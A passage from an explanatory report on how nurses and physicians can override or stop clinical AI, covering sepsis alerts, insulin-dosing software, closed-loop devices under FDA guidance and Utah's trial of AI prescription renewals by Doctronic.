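UC Davis described its rules differently. It told the *Journal* that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses were not disciplined for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who felt strongly that an alert made no sense for her patient should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician.

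"Contact the physician" could mean that the nurse only has to inform him, in which case she can hold the blood test, leave a message and carry on. It could also mean that she needs his agreement, in which case the test goes ahead unless he answers in time and agrees with her. Beebe understood the rule to require agreement, and the hospital's reply is consistent with both readings. The hospital's statements about final authority also differ slightly. UC Davis told the *Journal* that this authority lay with "the human physicians and nurses", but UC Davis Health says on its own page about AI that doctors and their patients make the final call on medical decisions, and does not mention nurses.

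The negative result doesn't settle whether the nurse should have been free to decline. Patients with leukaemia often have weak defences against infection, so a missed case of sepsis could be fatal, and a physician might reasonably have wanted the test even if sepsis was unlikely. The stronger complaint is that nobody with the authority to weigh those risks did so before she drew the blood. The record probably wouldn't show that anyone had disagreed, since a nurse who complies under protest leaves the same entries as one who agrees.

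Beebe has often criticized hospital software. The magazine of National Nurses United (2024), the largest American union of registered nurses, quotes her as saying that the sepsis alerts at UC Davis flagged patients who were very unlikely to have sepsis and missed others she had sent to intensive care. She sits on a nursing practice commission for the union's Californian affiliate. Scientific American (2026) reports similar complaints from her about a chest sensor that the hospital introduced in 2023. These stories add detail, but they come from one nurse, so they are not independent evidence.

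The magazine cites outside research in which a sepsis warning system used at hundreds of hospitals missed more than 67% of cases. The magazine does not name the system, so the figure may not describe the alerts at UC Davis.

The Nevadan's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes a second case, which involved treatment as well as testing. In the emergency room at Dignity Health in Henderson, Nevada, the computer flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of fluids. Adam Hart, a nurse there, found that the patient was on dialysis, which meant the patient's kidneys could not clear the extra fluid. The supervising nurse told Hart to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slow infusion instead only after a physician who happened to be nearby stepped in.

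Hart's case better supports giving nurses the power to pause treatment. He knew a specific fact that made the standard dose dangerous, and holding the drip for a few minutes would have done little harm. But he needed a physician who would answer quickly, because the patient still had to have some fluid and Hart could not choose the rate himself.

### Sepsis Watch and TREWS

Two well-known American systems do not leave the bedside nurse to handle the alert alone. Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. A deep-learning model ranks patients by their risk of sepsis, and a nurse monitors the results on a dashboard. This nurse belongs to the rapid-response team, which helps other staff with patients who are getting worse. When the model rates a patient as high risk, the nurse reads the chart and phones the senior emergency physician, who decides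 whether to treat for sepsis. The nurse then records the decision on the dashboard and checks that each step of treatment happens on time.

The dashboard records the risk level, the decision and the progress of treatment, but the physician's reasons, given by phone, are lost unless someone writes them down. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins's study of the project for the research institute Data & Society, describes how much unrecorded effort the nurses put into making those calls acceptable, for example by working out when and how to approach a busy physician.

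Unlike the warfarin alert at Penn, this arrangement has a named follow-up, but it also takes up experienced nurses' time. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse on the rapid-response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told the union's magazine that he could spend close to an hour on false alerts from a different warning system. For each one, he had to call the attending physician, and both then wrote a report. He said he found the sickest patients by asking other nurses whether they were worried about anyone.

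TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins, puts a sepsis alert in the patient's electronic record, where a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, can confirm or dismiss it. The software stores the answer and the time, so a reviewer can see who responded and how long it took. Henry and colleagues used these logs in a 2022 *Nature Medicine* study of five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Out of every 100 alerts, they confirmed about 34, evaluated 55 without confirming them and never evaluated 11.

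The evidence for the two systems also differs. Sendak and colleagues (2020) describe how Duke built and introduced Sepsis Watch, but their implementation study cannot show whether fewer patients died. In 2025, Valan and colleagues tested the model on records from a health system in Ohio and found that it still distinguished well between patients with and without sepsis. They did not test whether the nurse's phone call helps.

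Adams and colleagues published a large outcome study of TREWS in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

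The researchers did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late confirmation. Clinicians may confirm fastest when sepsis is obvious, and those who answer alerts promptly may also give better care in other ways. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but this only partly accounts for those differences. Suchi Saria, who led the work, also founded the company that sells the system. Because the analysis included only patients with sepsis, it could measure the harm from wrongly dismissing an alert but not the benefit of sparing patients unnecessary treatment by correctly dismissing one. Hospitals should not treat the study as a reason to discourage dismissals.

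Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) note that clinicians were somewhat ambivalent about both systems at first but came to accept them, and suggest that this is partly because sceptics can easily ignore them. They also say that hospitals' early warning systems for sepsis had tended not to change treatment or outcomes.

Newer randomised trials are more encouraging. In a trial published in *JAMA* at the end of 2024, Arabi and colleagues introduced an electronic sepsis alert in random order on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, so the trial is better evidence for alerting staff to sepsis than for using AI to do so.

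Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tested CONCERN, a system that learns from nurses' behaviour. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it tracks how often nurses check on a patient and what kinds of checks they make, because nurses look in more often, and write notes such as "seems off", when something worries them. In the trial of 74 hospital units and 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was about 36% lower on the units that used CONCERN. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, possibly because staff acted sooner.

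CONCERN uses a nurse's suspicion as part of its evidence, whereas the alert Beebe described did not take hers into account. But neither trial compared different rules about who may decline an alert. At Duke and Johns Hopkins, a physician or an advanced practice provider makes the decision on the alert. A bedside nurse who disagrees has someone to speak to at both places, which is better than the situation Beebe described, but she has no more formal power to decline the alert than Beebe did.

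### Four responses to sepsis advice

Software that recommends treatment for sepsis, as well as warning of it, gives clinicians more ways to disagree. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians from one large American hospital system to think aloud while choosing treatments for four real patients, using records from a database. Fifteen were senior physicians, six advanced practice providers and three physicians in specialist training. For three of the patients, each participant saw advice from a version of the AI Clinician, a model other researchers developed from past patients' records.

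The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups with similar readings. For each group, it estimates which of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) gave patients the best chance of survival. It updates this advice every four hours. Nobody had tested it prospectively on patients. The researchers picked moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

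The participants showed four patterns of behaviour:

| Response | What the clinician does | What an accept-or-override log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Decides as if the advice were not there | "Accepted" if the two happen to agree, otherwise "overridden" |
| Rely | Takes at least some part of the advice in every decision | Mostly "accepted" |
| Consider | Weighs the advice, then follows or rejects all of it | The final choice, without the weighing |
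| Negotiate | Follows some parts and changes, delays or rejects others | Whichever of the two labels fits less badly |

A log that records only acceptances and overrides cannot capture negotiation, where a clinician follows part of a recommendation or delays it. In one case, the AI recommended more fluids and more vasopressor for a 39-year-old woman with diabetes and poor kidney function. Most of the senior physicians who treated her without seeing the advice gave more fluids but did not change the vasopressor dose. A clinician who saw the advice and made the same choice would have followed half of it. If the software logged an override, a reviewer would think the clinician had rejected the fluids, and if it logged an acceptance, that the clinician had raised the vasopressor. The log also would not distinguish a clinician who planned to raise the vasopressor an hour later if the fluids failed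 from one who thought raising it was a mistake.

With "consider", the log records the clinician's choice correctly but not how the clinician reached it. A clinician who checks the advice against the blood pressure and agrees leaves the same entry as one who clicks without reading. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations, and argue that her acceptances carry almost no information. An "accepted" entry can also be misleading when the clinician ignored the AI. For a 74-year-old man with heart failure, most of the senior physicians who had no AI advice chose the same changes in fluids and vasopressor as the AI recommended. If they had seen the advice and ignored it, the log would have attributed their decision to the AI.

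A third option, "modified", would capture some of this, and Singh and colleagues include one in their proposal. It works best if staff can respond to each part of the advice separately. The UC Davis alert, for example, might have separate entries for the blood test, the fluids and the antibiotics, with "delayed until" among the choices. Asking for these details at every alert would add to alert fatigue, so a hospital might ask only when the order differs from the advice, though this would still miss clinicians who agree without thinking.

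The experiment is a limited guide to practice. The sessions were 20-to-50-minute video calls, and no patient's life depended on the answers. None of the participants was a bedside nurse, so the four responses describe people with the authority to choose a treatment. Participants found the AI more useful when it came with an explanation of how it had classified the patient, but they did not follow its advice more often. They saw the versions in a fixed order, with the explanations last, so they could have found the AI more useful partly because they had become used to it.

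### What nurses report about overriding

National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and Becker's Hospital Review reported figures from the survey alongside Beebe's story. Of the nurses surveyed, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Within that group of only about 250 nurses, 17% (about 40) said they could override the system, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor.

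The union ran a larger survey of about 2,300 members in early 2024. Advisory Board (2024) reports that 40% of nurses whose hospitals used software to predict outcomes, complications and discharge needs could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* reports that 29% could not override AI-generated categories when they disagreed with them. The second figure seems closer to measuring whether nurses may depart from the software, which matters more for the patient than whether they can change its scores.

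Both surveys come from National Nurses United, which has a strong position on AI. When it announced the 2024 results, the union called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union does not rule out AI that helps its members but is more critical than most American unions. The union also wants nurses to have the right to override AI without risking discipline, which some of the bills discussed later would provide. Nurses who had bad experiences with AI may have been more likely to answer the surveys. The results are good evidence that many nurses believe they cannot override AI, but a weak basis for estimating how many American nurses believe this. They also cannot show whether those nurses had understood their hospital's rules correctly, which was the point in dispute at UC Davis.

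TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports a more recent poll of 202 nurses, conducted in August 2026 by Black Book Research, a commercial firm, rather than by the union. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 51% said their employers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching. A third said they were less willing to report a near miss. The sample is small, but the results suggest that nurses, like clinicians whose overrides affect a skill rating, have a reason to avoid logging their disagreements.

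Wells and Park's study, which the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, covers fewer people in more detail. El Financiero reports that they held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot say how common the nurses' experiences are, or whether for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals differ. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

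The study's clearest example of a missing override concerns staffing, not treatment. Luke, a psychiatric nurse in Missouri identified by a pseudonym, said that nobody at his workplace could change the shifts published by Timpani, the scheduling software used by the hospital chain HCA Healthcare. He said a team in Nashville controlled the shifts and staff could reach that team only through the app. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it. It also said that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the software's effect.

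HCA is right that 16 volunteers from one union cannot show how Timpani performs at more than 130 hospitals. But Luke's claim was about whether anyone at his own workplace could change a shift, and he is a good witness to what happened when he asked. HCA's reply was about what nursing leaders are allowed to do. Both accounts could be accurate if the leaders at his hospital did not know they could change shifts or never did so. HCA could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how many schedule changes the leaders at each hospital made and how many requests they refused.

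## Closed-loop devices and computer-directed insulin

When a computer helps run an insulin drip, treatment is already under way and the rate must be adjusted repeatedly, whereas a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert is deciding whether to start something. Under a computer-directed protocol, the software recommends a rate and a nurse sets the pump. A closed-loop device monitors the patient and sets the pump itself.

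Systems that recommend a rate and closed-loop devices differ most when nobody acts. If a nurse is too busy to read a recommendation, the drip keeps running at the old rate, whereas a closed-loop device switches to the new rate whether or not anyone has looked at it. A device that adjusts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, far too many for a nurse to approve one by one, so staff supervise the device rather than each dose.

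### The loop and where a person can enter it

In September 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, which describes a loop with three parts. A sensor measures something in the patient, such as blood glucose. A control algorithm, or controller, compares the reading with a target and works out a dose. An actuator, here the insulin pump, delivers the dose. The sensor then picks up the change in the patient's glucose, and the cycle repeats. Other closed-loop devices adjust an anaesthetic according to brain activity, oxygen according to the oxygen level in the blood, or a vasopressor according to blood pressure.

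A very simple controller could use this formula:

rate = usual rate + k × (measured glucose − target)

As an invented example, suppose the usual rate is 2 units of insulin an hour, the target is 140 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and k is 0.02. At a glucose of 240, the pump delivers 4 units an hour. At 90 it delivers 1 unit an hour, and at 40 it stops. Real controllers are more complicated, partly because insulin takes time to work. A controller that didn't account for the insulin still acting from earlier doses would keep adding more, and the patient's glucose would fall too low an hour or two later.

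If a faulty sensor reads 240 when the true value is 140, the controller doubles the insulin for a patient who is already at target. A nurse given the same bad advice might remember that the last reading was 145 and repeat the test, but in a closed loop the extra insulin would already be going in.

| Part of the loop | What a person can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Check it against a blood sample, recalibrate it or replace it | The pump keeps acting on false readings until someone finishes the check |
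| Controller | Change the target, lower the maximum dose or leave automatic mode | Insulin already in the body keeps working |
| Pump | Set the rate by hand or stop it | The patient may be left with no insulin |
| Patient | Give sugar or change the feed | The controller sees glucose rise and adds insulin |

### How often nurses overrode computer-directed insulin

Paper insulin protocols are usually if-then flow charts. *Space GlucoseControl system for blood glucose control in intensive care patients* explains that more advanced software can use a patient's response to earlier doses to predict how much insulin they need. *Design and implementation of GRIP* (Vogelzang, Zijlstra and Nijsten, 2005) describes an early program at a surgical intensive care unit in Groningen, the Netherlands. The program collected each glucose result from the laboratory database, prompted the nurse for further clinical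 information, and then recommended a pump rate and a time for the next blood test. The nurse could stop the intervention at each recommendation, because the pump rate did not change until the nurse set it.

Nurses using programs like this rarely depart from the advice. *Glucose control in intensive care* reports that users of Space GlucoseControl in two units, in Graz and Zurich, overrode 59 of 3,285 recommended doses (1.8%). Clinicians override drug alerts far more often. One likely reason is that a nurse running an insulin drip has to choose some rate, so the software helps with a decision she already has to make. Computerisation may also help. *Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm* cites earlier studies in which nurses' adherence to new insulin protocols, some of them on paper, ranged from 55% to 88%.

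A high acceptance rate doesn't show that nurses trust the software, though. In Graz, 31 of the 33 nurses who returned a questionnaire rated the system's efficacy favourably. In Zurich only 2 of 18 did, yet the two units did not differ significantly in how often users overrode the advice. Most of the Zurich nurses did not return the questionnaire, and they may have thought better of the system. But at least some nurses were following advice they doubted.

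When users in Graz and Zurich overrode the software, they gave less insulin than it recommended 54 times out of 59. Some set the drip to zero when the software recommended 0.6 units an hour, and some set 5 units when it recommended 15. One of the main reasons was unease about the proposed rate. A fixed list of reason codes would probably not include unease, although a nurse who feels uneasy may have noticed something they cannot yet explain.

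Nurses also tended to give less insulin than recommended in *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, a much smaller study. They overrode 23 of 194 recommendations (12%), lowering the rate 15 times and raising it 8 times. For one patient, the protocol recommended 6 units an hour for three hours, and the nurse gave 3 units an hour for two hours. Halving the dose and checking sooner resembles the "negotiate" response that Sivaraman and colleagues saw in sepsis treatment. The STAR researchers recorded the recommended rate and interval next to the ones the nurse chose, so a reviewer can see what the nurse changed. In a less cautious override, the nurse gave 2 units an hour when the options were 1 unit an hour for three hours or no insulin for two.

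This caution is understandable because severe hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, can quickly cause a seizure or brain damage, while moderately high glucose usually causes harm more slowly. The review *Automated insulin delivery systems in hospitals* reports that hypoglycaemia affects about 10% of patients in intensive care and 3.5% on other wards, and that it is strongly linked with mortality. A nurse may also expect more blame for giving too much insulin than for giving too little.

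LOGIC-2, a randomised trial, is a stricter test of nurses' judgement because the researchers assessed whether overrides were justified. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* reports 240 minor and 147 major overrides among the 777 patients whose nurses used the software, together about 1.9% of glucose measurements. The researchers judged only 14 of the major overrides to be justified, two of them to avoid hypoglycaemia. These figures suggest that major overrides were usually mistakes, although, as with drug alerts, that judgement depends on the criteria, and a reviewer who knows how the patient's glucose later behaved has an advantage over the nurse.

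The override count also leaves out 80 of the 777 patients for whom the software went unused for more than eight hours, a bigger departure than an override. Some of these gaps may have had good explanations, such as a technical fault, but a hospital that tracked only overrides would never look for them.

Glucose control in the trial was better with the software than with experienced nurses working without it, and severe hypoglycaemia was no more common. The software also called for more frequent blood tests, which may account for part of the improvement. Patients in the software group received more insulin, a median of 32 units a day compared with 27, on the same amount of carbohydrate. So nurses working alone gave less insulin than the software would have, which fits the direction of the overrides in Graz, Zurich and Liège. Kristen Kulasa of UC San Diego reports in her summary for *Hospital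 Diabetes Meeting 2020* that staff follow computer-guided drips more closely than typical paper protocols, and that patients on them spend more time in the target range.

These studies do not prove that overriding caused poor control. In the study of the dynamic insulin algorithm, conducted outside intensive care, most episodes of hypoglycaemia occurred after staff departed from the protocol. The departures may have caused those episodes, or staff may have departed from the protocol because the patient was already unstable. Only a trial that varied nurses' freedom to override could distinguish these explanations, but these studies compared ways of choosing a dose.

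### What regulators ask of a device that doses by itself

FDA's guidance is nonbinding and is written for manufacturers, not hospitals. It refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard on developing closed-loop controllers, for many details. The two documents give considerable guidance on which controls a device should offer, but leave the hospital to decide which staff may use those controls.

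A fallback mode is the predefined state a device enters when automatic control fails or someone switches it off, though FDA's own definition covers only faults. In FDA's example, a drug pump whose sensor becomes disconnected warns the user and continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. If the insulin pump in the invented example were running at 4 units an hour when its sensor fell off, keeping that rate would continue a dose meant for a glucose of 240 long after the glucose had fallen. Dropping to zero would leave the patient without insulin. Returning to the usual 2 units an hour might be safe for a short time, if someone starts testing the patient's blood by hand.

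FDA also recommends that a fallback mode not interfere with a user who wants to take over. Manufacturers should consider how long the user needs to react, whether she can reach the controls and what training she has had. If a manufacturer relies on the user to notice a danger and step in, it should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. This is sensible, because a nurse may not intervene as the manual assumes, especially in the middle of the night.

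The nurse also has to know what the device is doing. FDA recommends that the display show the current mode, any change of mode and the reason for the change. When the device switches to manual control, it should show how much drug it has given, the patient's recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. When it returns to automatic control, it should prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, if a nurse injected 4 units of insulin by hand and then turned automatic control back on, the pump could dose the patient without accounting for the injection.

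Alarms are difficult because a closed-loop device can hide the signs that normally trigger them. Suppose a patient on an automated vasopressor drip begins to bleed internally. His blood pressure starts to fall, but the device raises the dose and the pressure returns to normal, so the bedside monitor does not sound an alarm. Without the device, a nurse would have seen the pressure drop or noticed that she kept having to turn up the drip. FDA warns of this problem and recommends that devices show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. It also recommends that they signal when they are close to their limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

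FDA suggests that the device keep a log for later review, covering its settings and measurements, every change of mode, the number of adjustments and clinician interventions, and everything users enter. This log is much more detailed than the one most alert systems keep, and an investigator could use it to reconstruct what the pump did minute by minute. But the list doesn't include who intervened or why, so the log might show that someone left automatic mode at 02:14 but not the reason. The hospital has to record that in the patient's record.

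FDA lists skill degradation among the hazards of automation. A nurse who has not adjusted a vasopressor by hand for six months will do it less well, and she will have to do it when a patient is too difficult for the device to manage. Giving nurses authority to take over is therefore of little use unless they also practice doing so. FDA suggests simulations in which trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency.

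These expectations apply to AI, but FDA gives no specific recommendations on controllers that use machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss their designs with the agency. It still wants a description of the model, how the manufacturer trained it, and how well the training patients represent the intended ones. The scope of the standard, as given in its consolidated text (IEC, 2020), includes adaptive controllers and neural networks, so a manufacturer cannot treat an AI controller as outside it.

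Neither document has changed substantially since. FDA still lists the 2023 version of its guidance as final. It has since added a cover note referring manufacturers to its revised quality system rule, effective February 2, 2026, but the advice on fallback and takeover is unchanged. The IEC standard dates from 2007 and was amended in 2013 and 2020. As of June 2026, ANSI, the American standards body, listed the 2020 version as the most recent. A revision may be close, because IEC planned a second edition for after 2024 and its listing for the first amendment, IEC (2013), gives 2026 as the stability date, when the committee must confirm, amend, replace or withdraw the standard.

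### Why a stop needs a plan

On a closed-loop device, "stop" can mean stopping the automation, which leaves the treatment running at a rate that a person controls, or stopping the treatment itself. A nurse who distrusts the controller usually wants to stop only the automation. If the most visible button stops the treatment, she may unintentionally harm the patient by pressing it.

How quickly depends on the treatment. The table gives illustrative plans for three of them, which a hospital would need to adapt.

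| Treatment | If delivery simply stops | Who takes over | Starting setting | First checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin drip, type 1 diabetes | Acids can build up dangerously in the blood within hours | Bedside nurse, under a standing protocol | The protocol's rate for a fresh glucose result | Glucose within the hour, then hourly |
| Vasopressor drip | Blood pressure can collapse within minutes | Intensive-care nurse, with a physician on the way | The last rate that kept pressure steady, if the readings were sound | Continuous blood pressure |
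| Mechanical ventilation | Oxygen can fall dangerously within a minute or two | Intensive-care nurse or respiratory therapist | Preset ventilator settings, or a hand-squeezed bag if the machine fails | Oxygen level and chest movement at once, blood gases soon after |

Continuing an intervention can be just as dangerous as stopping it. If a patient's feeding tube blocks, an insulin drip that was right a few minutes ago can cause hypoglycaemia, and the nurse may need to stop the insulin and give glucose. A stop procedure therefore has to begin by identifying what has gone wrong. If the sensor is faulty, staff need to take manual control. If the dose is wrong, they need to change it. If the patient is deteriorating rapidly, they need to give emergency treatment without the device interfering.

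The person who takes over must also have the authority to run the treatment. Without a protocol or order that covers manual control, a nurse who leaves automatic mode can see that the dose is wrong but cannot choose another, like Adam Hart with his dialysis patient. The order that starts the closed loop should state what happens when the loop ends.

An order for an insulin drip might allow the nurse to leave automatic mode whenever she doubts the readings or the dose. She would then test the patient's blood, set the rate from the ward's protocol and repeat the test within an hour. She would call the physician if glucose is below 70 or above 300 mg/dL, or if the protocol does not cover the patient. If the physician does not answer within ten minutes, she would call a named senior colleague. Automatic control could resume once someone has found the cause of the problem, checked the sensor against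 a blood sample and entered all the insulin given by hand. The exact numbers would vary between hospitals, but it is important that the patient has both a set insulin rate and a responsible person at every step.

Staffing limits how many devices a hospital can stop at once. One nurse can adjust one drip by hand without much trouble, but if a software fault forced a hospital to take 20 pumps out of automatic mode on the same night, it would need enough trained nurses to adjust 20 drips by hand and test each patient's blood every hour.

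### Patients who bring their own pump

Some patients with diabetes arrive at the hospital wearing an automated insulin pump that they operate themselves. The patient may have used the device for years, while the nurse may never have seen that model. The hospital did not choose the pump and does not control its settings, as it usually would.

The American Diabetes Association expanded its discussion of technology in hospital in its 2026 standards of care. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) covers pumps and automated insulin delivery in adult inpatients as well as glucose sensors. The association has for years supported letting patients who can manage their own devices continue to use them in hospital, under supervision. The ability to manage the device is the important condition, because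 a patient who was capable at admission can be sedated, feverish or confused by evening.

While the patient is capable, he can reasonably pause the pump for the same reasons as at home, such as a falling glucose level, as long as he tells the nurse. He should not change the settings for a new hospital treatment, such as steroids, without consulting the team. If the patient is unresponsive with low glucose, the nurse should be able to suspend or remove the pump without waiting for permission, then treat him and call the physician. In less urgent cases, she should check his glucose with a blood test and ask the patient and the physician before touching the device. Many automated pumps stop insulin when they predict low glucose, so zero delivery on the screen doesn't necessarily mean a fault.

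The physician decides whether to make a planned change from the pump to another form of insulin. Common reasons are major surgery, critical illness, confusion, a risk of self-harm, or supplies running out. A patient with type 1 diabetes needs the replacement insulin before the pump is removed. The pump delivers only fast-acting insulin, so he has no long-acting reserve, and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, can develop within hours. If a nurse removes the pump at six for an operation at seven and leaves the insulin order to the surgical team, the patient goes without a treatment he needs to survive. If the ward gives its routine insulin injections while the pump is still running, he gets a double dose.

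The nurse also needs to know how to detach the device. Many pumps connect to the body by a thin tube that she can disconnect. Others, including the Omnipod, stick directly to the skin and have to be discarded once removed.

A recent trial, AIDING, shows that automated insulin delivery can work on ordinary wards when the hospital provides the device. It compared the Omnipod 5 with several insulin injections a day in adults outside intensive care whose glucose was hard to manage. Both groups wore glucose sensors. The consent form, *Automated Insulin Delivery for Inpatients With Dysglycemia (AIDING) Randomized Controlled Trial* (2025), allowed for up to 135 participants at three American centres. ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (2026) reports that patients on the pump spent 67.7% of the time with glucose between 70 and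 180 mg/dL, compared with 40.8% for those on injections. The number of hypoglycaemic events was similar.

The result is impressive, but the pump was not the only difference between the groups. The study team managed insulin treatment for patients on the pump, while the other patients' ordinary physicians and diabetes consultants managed theirs. Some of the benefit may have come from closer attention by specialists. Ward nurses gave the insulin in both groups, and staff calibrated the sensors twice a day. Alarms sounded when glucose fell below 80 or stayed above 300 for an hour. Patients have much less supervision when they run their own pumps out of sight of a busy nurse who can't be sure they are using them correctly, so the trial provides little evidence about how often such patients need someone to step in.

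Reviewing what happened is also harder with a patient's own device. The history of doses and pauses is usually in the pump, the patient's phone or the manufacturer's online account, and it leaves with him when he goes home. FDA recommends that the labelling of closed-loop devices explain who has access to the log, but the hospital still has to ask for it. Unless a nurse writes down each pause and its reason at the time, the hospital's record may show that the patient's glucose rose overnight but not that anyone had stopped his insulin.

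## Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah has agreed to let software write orders for patients at home, which goes further than letting a closed-loop pump adjust a treatment that a clinician has already ordered, usually with a nurse nearby. On January 6, 2026, the state announced a trial with Doctronic, a New York start-up whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. The plan is to remove physicians from most renewals in stages, but about seven months in, a physician was still approving each one.

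Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* lists lower costs and better care among the partnership's aims. Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber, so the trial needed a waiver. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office cannot grant a waiver without the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing. The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is still headed "draft", but all three parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The Division promises not to pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the terms.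 According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### What the software may renew

The service is for Utah residents who already have a prescription for one of 192 listed drugs. Most are common long-term medicines, such as blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives, but the original list also had riskier ones, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. The service excludes controlled substances and injections. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

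Suppose the man with the clot in his lung has gone home on apixaban and has no refills left. Apixaban, a newer anti-clotting drug, is on the list, though warfarin is not. He opens a free account, proves his identity through an outside verification company and photographs his pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records.

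The software then asks the patient what he takes the drug for, whether it is working and whether he has had side effects or other symptoms. It also asks about new illnesses, allergies, recent blood tests and everything else he takes. If his answers fit its clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. In the first phase of the trial, a physician must agree before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In the second and third phases, the software sends it without anyone's prior approval.

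### The stop-points in order

| Stop-point | Who acts | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Software | The drug is not on the list, or the request would change the treatment | No renewal |
| Identity and label check | Software | It cannot match the patient's name or read the prescription | It turns the patient away with a technical support address |
| Referral | Software, then a Doctronic physician | A newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting answers, a complex case or a possible complication | The physician decides |
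| Patient's request | Patient | He wants a person to review the case, at any point in the process | A physician reviews it |
| Phase One review | Physician | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | The prescription waits for approval |
| Phase Two review | Physician | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | The physician checks it after the software has acted |
| Phase Three review | Physician | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals | Most renewals get no individual review |
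| Pharmacist's check | Pharmacist | Any clinical concern about a renewal, which must be marked as coming from an AI system | The pharmacist refers it to a Doctronic physician |
| Ending the trial | State AI office | Any reason, at any time | Doctronic loses its protection from enforcement |

Accounts of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico story, says physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test than 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in Phase Two, but the agreement requires checks of all of them. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the plan may have changed since the parties signed the agreement. The agreement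 lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum results for moving to the next phase.

In Phase Three the pharmacist will usually be the only professional who sees a renewal before the patient takes the drug. The pharmacist can also check things the software can't, such as the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug (Drug Topics, 2026). But a pharmacist's referral goes to a physician who works with Doctronic, not to the one who first prescribed the drug. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the original prescriber gets no alert about a renewal, although Doctronic sends the data to Surescripts, where the prescriber's record system may pick it up. The physician who knows the patient best may therefore never have a chance to object.

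The state has broad power to end the trial, but doing so would cut off every patient's renewals at once. For a smaller problem, the office can demand a corrective plan or impose extra safeguards.

### Logs, reports and liability

The agreement says Doctronic will log every decision point in the AI system and keep the log available for review. It does not say who may see the log, how long the company must keep it, or whether a physician who rejects a renewal must record why. It also exempts the software from a telehealth rule that would require it to create medical records and make them available to patients. Other laws may still give the man access to his data, but the agreement gives him no easy way to find out why the software renewed his apixaban.

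Each month, Doctronic must tell the office how many requests the software accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the two agreed. It must also report complaints and supply excerpts from a random sample of cases. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the trial.

Doctronic must report harm from a renewal only if it becomes aware of the harm, which is a significant limit. If the man bled and went to an emergency department, the staff and his own physician might not know who had renewed his prescription. About three months into the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, showed no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. That is mildly reassuring, but harm could easily have gone unreported.

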